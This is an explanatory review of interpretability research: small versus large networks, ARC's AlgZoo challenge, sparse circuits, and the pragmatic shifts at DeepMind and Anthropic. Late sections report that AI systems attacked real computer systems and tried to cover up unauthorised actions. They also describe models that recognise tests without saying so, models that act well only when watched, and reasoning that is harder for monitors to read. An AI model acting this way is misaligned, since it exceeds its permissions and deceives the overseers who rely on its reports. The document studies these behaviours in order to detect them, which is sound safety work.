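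The model used the same method for weekdays and hours. Deleting 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's total, reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while deleting all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons formed groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and none had the natural period of 7, 12 or 24.

The small transformers therefore correctly suggested how a language model might represent numbers, but they were a poor guide to how it would answer a question about months. A network trained only to add modulo 113 does not need ordinary addition, whereas a language model is trained on ordinary sums far more often than modular ones and can adapt what it has learned. The model did represent the months in a circle, but the circle had little to do with the calculation, so finding a familiar shape in a large model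 is weak evidence that it uses a familiar algorithm. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and did not explain how it converts 14 to February.

Even the circles depend on details that a small experiment might not reproduce. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that in models trained only on addition, their appearance depends on how the software splits numbers into tokens. If an answer spans several tokens, the model has to calculate each one as a sum modulo 1,000, which encourages circles. The paper also found that models with similar representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in how those representations work.

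### Do circuits persist as models grow?

The largest early test came in 2023, when Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. Standard methods, such as tracing which parts of the model contribute directly to the answer, still worked at this size and identified a small set of important attention heads and MLP layers. Explaining what the heads did was harder. Some seemed to recognise an answer by its position in the list. This explanation worked for the usual labels A to D but was only partial when the researchers used random letters.

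Other researchers have compared models of different sizes on the same task. One popular task is completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Curt Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that Pythia models used a consistent method across all the sizes they studied, though it differed from the one in GPT-2. The larger models used more parts to carry it out.

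Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, looked for a way to tell whether two models use the same method without first working out what that method is. They made variants of each model by altering parts that do not affect the task. If two models work in the same way, a variant of the first should resemble the second model about as often as it resembles its own original. They scored each pair from 0, when the variants always resemble their own originals more, to 1, when the variants resemble either model equally often.

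The researchers checked the score on 600 small networks that used six known algorithms to decide whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The score distinguished the algorithms well. On the sentence about John and Mary, average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two model families, but 0.13 between Pythia and GPT-2. Pythia-160M matched Pythia-2.8B, which has more than 17 times as many parameters, so an explanation of the smaller model should also apply to the larger one.

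This is good evidence that a small model can stand in for a large one on a simple task if both belong to the same family. Similar design and training mattered more than similar size. However, researchers must still find the circuits before they can run the test, and that is the hard part. Sun and Toneva made their variants using circuits that earlier studies had already found in these models.

### Training models to have readable circuits

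All these methods try to explain a network after training. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers in which most of the weights had to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes computations much easier to follow through the network.

One task was to close a string of text in Python code, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In one model, one neuron detected quotation marks of either kind and another distinguished single from double. An attention head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. Across the tasks, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

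The group estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability, and they had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. Finding readable circuits in a specially trained model also does not explain how an ordinary one works. The group tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, but the results were preliminary.

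### Taking apart the parameters

Parameter decomposition works on an ordinary model's weights instead of its activity. Bushnaq and colleagues split each table of weights into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction of activity and writes another. A separate network estimates which pieces matter for each token. The goal is to use as few pieces as possible for each token while keeping the model's output the same.

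A piece counts as unimportant only if removing it is harmless no matter which other unimportant pieces are also removed. If two pieces have effects on the output that cancel out, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as important. There are too many combinations to test them all, so during training the method tries random ones and also searches for those whose removal does the most damage.

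Earlier versions of the method had worked on toy models and a single layer of GPT-2. Bushnaq and colleagues applied theirs to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, and the method used about 10,000. On average, 205 were important for each token. In separate runs that allowed between half and four times as many pieces, the number used stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This suggests that there may be a natural number of pieces, as there was not for the features in Bricken's dictionaries.

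In the two-layer network from 2021, one attention head copied information from each token to the next. The four-layer model has a similar head, but the method showed that the computation directing its attention is spread over several heads. Removing the interaction between two pieces eliminated most of the attention to recent tokens in all of these heads. Studying one head at a time would have revealed only part of this mechanism.

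The decomposition still loses much of what the model learned. Using only the important pieces, or adding random amounts of the others, raised the loss from 2.71 to between 2.84 and 3.02, which means the model typically gave the correct token 12% to 27% less probability. Late in training, even improvements of this size take a lot of compute, so the decomposed model was only as good as the original had been after 8% to 27% of its training. That compares reasonably well with the 10% for GPT-4, especially since the GPT-4 test replaced only one layer, but the models are too different for a close comparison.

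A long search for harmful combinations also broke the decomposition. The output was still fairly close to the original after 20 steps of searching but had little resemblance to it after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a good decomposition should withstand every such search, but they have not established how much searching it should withstand. The model they decomposed is also about a thousandth the size of Chinchilla.

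## How far to understand small networks before turning to large ones

The methods that researchers carried over to large models all left part of the computation unexplained. Some researchers think the field should first learn to explain a tiny network completely, and others think it should stop making complete explanation its main goal. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks meant to show how hard complete explanation is. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and were trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC, a nonprofit that looks for ways to predict what AI systems will do before they do it, believes it more or less fully understands one network with 32 parameters. It has worked hard on another with 432 but does not fully understand it.

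### What ARC counts as understanding

ARC treats an explanation of a network as an estimate of how well it performs, deduced from its structure, and calls this a mechanistic estimate. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting its mistakes. If a network has to choose among ten positions, someone who had never looked at it could estimate that it is right 10% of the time. That would count as a mechanistic estimate, but a very poor one, so ARC needed ways to judge the quality of such estimates.

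In practice, a good estimate of a network's accuracy should come at least as close to the true value as sampling would with the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that a procedure for making such estimates always exists, provided it also receives suitable advice about the network, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

Surprise accounting is stricter. An outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of surprise, so calling a coin toss correctly carries one bit and a one-in-1,024 coincidence carries ten. An explanation's total includes the surprise of each fact about the weights that it relies on and that could easily have been otherwise, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. Training also uses bits, because it selects a network that works from many that would not. ARC claims full understanding only if the explanation's total surprise is as low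 as the number of bits that training used. An explanation that lists what the network does in every case will usually fail, since each item adds to the total.

### A network with ten parameters

The smallest network that ARC works through reads two numbers, *a* and then *b*, and gives the position of the second-largest, which is simply the smaller one. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it takes in one number at a time and updates the same neurons after each. It has two neurons, *p* and *q*. ARC first rescaled them, which changes none of the network's answers, so that the weights on the incoming numbers became exactly +1 and −1. After the first number, the neurons hold

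*p* = ReLU(*a*)

*q* = ReLU(−*a*)

and after the second they hold

*p′* = ReLU(*b* − *w*₁*p* + *w*₂*q*)

*q′* = ReLU(−*b* + *w*₃*p* − *w*₄*q*)

The network then gives each position a score and chooses the higher one:

First position: *u*₁*p′* − *u*₂*q′*

Second position: −*u*₃*p′* + *u*₄*q′*

In this form, all eight remaining weights are positive. In the trained network, *w*₁ and *w*₄ are at most 1, and *w*₂ and *w*₃ are at least 1.

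The network is easiest to follow if all eight weights equal 1. The formulas for the neurons then reduce to *p′* = ReLU(*b* − *a*) and *q′* = ReLU(*a* − *b*). If the numbers are 3 and 1, *p′* is 0 and *q′* is 2. The scores are then −2 and 2, so the network correctly chooses the second position. ARC built this version by hand, and it always chooses correctly.

The trained weights are not all 1, so the network can make mistakes. Let *D* be the second position's score minus the first's, which should be positive when *a* is larger and negative when *b* is larger. Because the neurons use ReLU, *D* has a simple formula in each of a few regions. The table gives the three regions for a positive *a*, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are positive numbers that depend on the weights.

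| Second number | Active neurons | *D* is proportional to | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below *w*₁*a* | *q′* | *w*₃*a* − *b* | Always right |
| Between *w*₁*a* and *w*₃*a* | Both | *c*₁*a* − *c*₂*b* | Right unless *a* and *b* are almost equal |
| Above *w*₃*a* | *p′* | *w*₁*a* − *b* | Always right |

Three similar regions cover the cases where *a* is negative. All the mistakes therefore come from the two middle regions, where the network's answer changes at *b* = (*c*₁/*c*₂)*a* instead of at *b* = *a*. Training had made *c*₁ and *c*₂ equal to within about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹). If *a* is 1, the network is wrong only when *b* falls in an interval about 0.0005 wide next to 1.

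To turn this into an error rate, ARC treated each pair of numbers as a point on a plane. It drew both numbers from the standard bell curve, which makes every direction from the origin equally likely. The wrong answers fill two thin wedges, each about 1/4,096 of a radian wide, out of the 2π radians in a full circle. The predicted error rate is therefore

2 × (1/4,096) ÷ 2π ≈ 1/13,000

which is very close to the rate ARC measured. The deduction took a handful of operations. Sampling would need about 1.3 million trials to estimate such a rare error to within 10%.

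The explanation relied on these facts about the weights:

| Fact | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of the four *w* weights is above or below 1 | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in the two middle regions, at 11 bits each | 22 |

The total is 40 bits, with almost no surprise remaining, because the calculation was essentially exact. The four bits for the outer regions may be unnecessary, since the sizes of the *w* weights already determine which coefficient is larger there. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection that training had to do, and is fairly comfortable claiming to understand the network fully. This comparison is the least rigorous part of the argument, because ARC did not measure how many bits training used. The only firm limit it gives is the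 storage the weights take up, which would be 320 bits at 32 bits per weight.

### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking every region works for the ten-parameter network, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the list, so this soon becomes impossible. The 32-parameter network has four neurons, takes a list of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC found approximate symmetries among its regions, so it could treat several as one. Its estimates were then roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, though it is less sure than with the ten-parameter one. ARC also used the analysis to build a better version by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

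The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. After each number, its neurons have 65,536 possible on-off combinations, although many of these may never occur. The weights hold fewer than 14,000 bits at 32 bits each, so an explanation that used even one bit per combination could easily exceed that limit. ARC instead looked for neurons with recognisable functions.

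It found that neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. The invented example below shows their values after each of three numbers.

```
Number read:     2    5    3
Neuron 2:        0    2    5
Neuron 4:        2    3    0
Sum (record):    2    5    5
```

Three more neurons use this record. Neuron 7 calculates how far the latest number falls below it. Neurons 6 and 1 do nearly the same, but each ignores one particular earlier number when calculating the record. This helps with the task because when the ignored number is the largest, the largest remaining number is the second-largest overall. ARC extended the idea by building a network by hand that ignores each of the ten positions in turn and is right 99% of the time.

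By the standards of much work on larger models, this would be a good start on an explanation. But most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its handmade network. The descriptions of the five neurons are also only approximate, and the errors are larger for more complicated neurons. Most importantly, ARC could not use what it knew to estimate the 95.3% well.

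### An open challenge

ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its structure as efficiently as sampling does. A method could get one network right by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the error over many altered versions. Matching sampling is hard because one run of the network takes only about 2,900 multiplications. An ordinary laptop can try 10,000 lists in well under a second, which would normally give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

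As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a method that meets the challenge. People who attempted it online have described what several more neurons do, but they relied partly on patterns they saw while running the network, and ARC wants researchers to deduce those patterns from the weights.

ARC has also been working on the estimation problem in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better ways to estimate the average outputs of these networks. jamesrahenry, a security engineer who came 133rd of 311 in the first phase, described the methods that entrants had made public by August. The best of these methods ran the networks on carefully chosen inputs. One team tested the main alternative, a set of formulas that follow the distribution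 of activity from layer to layer, by replacing every approximation with the true value. Even this version would have finished only about fifth.

The contest does not show that sampling is always better. Formulas do better on wide, shallow networks. When jamesrahenry compared the two basic approaches on networks of different sizes, they nearly tied at the contest's size of 32 layers of 256 neurons. The contest's networks also had random weights, so they contained no learned algorithm that an explanation could use.

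The theory has had mixed results too. ARC had hoped to prove that a mechanistic estimate can always do slightly better than sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) presents estimates that do so for several kinds of problem, including the fraction of solutions that satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample doesn't affect the original conjecture that an estimate can at least match sampling.

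### Why finish the small networks first

ARC argues that large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to explain a language model completely must be able to explain AlgZoo's networks. It thinks ambitious researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding very complex models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. The field should probably be able to explain networks with a few hundred parameters easily before it attempts those with billions.

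The demand for completeness comes from a worry about safety. A very capable model might behave well whenever it suspects a test and cause a disaster only in rare circumstances, so no amount of sampling would show the problem. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how mechanistic estimates might help. Developers would record structure as it formed during training and use that record to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure. They would then train the model to lower that probability, without having to see a failure first. A partial explanation would be much less useful, because the dangerous behaviour might be in the part that nobody had explained.

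The argument that AlgZoo must come first is weaker than it looks. A language model that can find the second-largest number need not do it the way a small recurrent network does, just as Llama did not use the small transformers' method to add months. Small networks may also be harder to explain for their size. ARC's handmade solution to the ten-number task uses 22 neurons, while the trained network has only 16 and may rely on compromises that a larger one could avoid. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. Researchers could explain most of the modular addition network, despite its 512 neurons, because its algorithm was regular.

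ARC has a good answer to anyone who already claims to explain large models. If researchers cannot explain the accuracy of a network with 432 parameters, they do not have a general method that could explain the accuracy of one with eight billion.

### Ambition without starting small

Other researchers also want full explanations but expect to get them by improving their methods on language models. Leo Gao, whose group trained the sparse transformers with readable circuits, argued for this in 2025. Work on sparse transformers and parameter decomposition gives the position some support, because with both methods researchers can measure how much of a model's performance an explanation preserves and try to increase that amount. But sparse models still take a lot of compute, and decomposition loses much of what a model has learned.

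Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in November 2026, makes a more optimistic case. It argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model, InceptionV1, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network recovers it, and knows of no published circuit that spreads a feature into unrelated neurons and later recovers it.

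Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping the same size and training data, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the new last layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

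The change in language models is just as large. In Bricken's one-layer transformer from 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job if you count their positive and negative activity separately. In many neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs, those jobs grew out of a single one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

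If this is right, researchers drew wrong conclusions about large models from small and early ones. The toy model of superposition would still be correct about networks with too little room for many rare features, but that condition would matter less in modern models. But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and two.

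A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers more systematic evidence that short descriptions can predict when neurons become active. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) reports the paper's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised the loss by only 2.9%. While praising the work, testingthewaters points out that interpretability was supposed to explain, and even anticipate, harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had foreseen. A description that works on ordinary text may not explain or anticipate such behaviour.

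In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested individual neurons on safety tasks. Neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at changing a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had hidden in a model. So neurons in large models are more useful than most of the field had assumed. But this level of understanding is still far from ARC's standard, because knowing what most neurons respond to does not yield an estimate of how often the model will be wrong. ARC knew what five neurons did in its 432-parameter network and still could not produce such an estimate.

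### Judging explanations by what they are good for

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind no longer aims for full explanation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Nanda, Engels and colleagues in December 2025, announced that the team had moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI turns out well. The team would choose problems where its skills gave it an advantage and measure its progress by experiment. The change is somewhat significant because Neel Nanda had led the work on modular addition, one of the most complete explanations of a trained network.

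The best argument for this approach is that researchers can easily misjudge whether an explanation is good. For instance, when the DeepMind team tested sparse autoencoders on harmful requests, the test exposed a weakness that the team might not have found by inspecting the features. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites as an influential example Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. That question matters for safety whether or not anyone can explain the rest of the model.

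Natural language autoencoders show what researchers can do without working up from small networks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy learns to describe the model's internal activity in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have carried much of the information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used the method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

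The method's training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true or readable descriptions, so a fluent description could still be wrong. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods. They found that the descriptions became more informative as training continued, but an informative description of a model's activity does not show how the model computes its answer.

ARC would object that such tasks test tools only on problems that researchers already know how to recognise. A tool could do well on all of them and still miss a model that had learned to hide something new. Pragmatists would reply that ARC's alternative does not yet work for a network with 432 parameters, and companies are already using far larger models. Which side is right depends partly on how soon dangerous models arrive. Slow progress on small networks could still be useful if those models are many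 years away, but a method that came after the models it was meant to check would be of little use.

A sceptic of the whole programme could object to both sides that a large network may have no explanation short enough for a person to understand. The difficulty of AlgZoo makes this more plausible, and the pragmatic approach does not refute it, since a tool can be useful without explaining much. ARC avoids the objection because it does not require a person to understand the result. It wants an algorithm that finds the structure and calculates the estimate, and it concedes that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for this.

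### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic researchers made the original case for starting with very small transformers. For years, the company's interpretability team aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts. Jack Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that this was no longer the team's main focus. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

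Lindsey's main reason is that the company needs help with present problems. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did such things and what in the situation prompted it. The model's written reasoning may not show this, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Interpretability researchers can look at the model's internal activity instead.

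The difficulty of the original goal was also a factor. Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved hard, whereas translating its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already bases some of the monitors it runs on its models on tools that do this translation, but the team does not yet trust them as the main defence.

The team's current work includes detecting bad intentions that a model does not state and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise from their training, including descriptions at a higher level than individual components. So it has kept some long-term science but no longer organises it around a complete list of parts.

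This is strong evidence about what a leading laboratory finds useful now, but weaker evidence about whether complete explanation is possible. Most of Lindsey's reasons concern urgency and would apply even if full explanation were certain to succeed in ten years. But a team with some of the field's best tools and direct access to frontier models has also found the goal harder than it hoped. ARC could accept this and still say that nobody has tried hard enough on the small networks. A method that met the 432-parameter challenge and then worked on a larger network without years of further analysis would help support that view.
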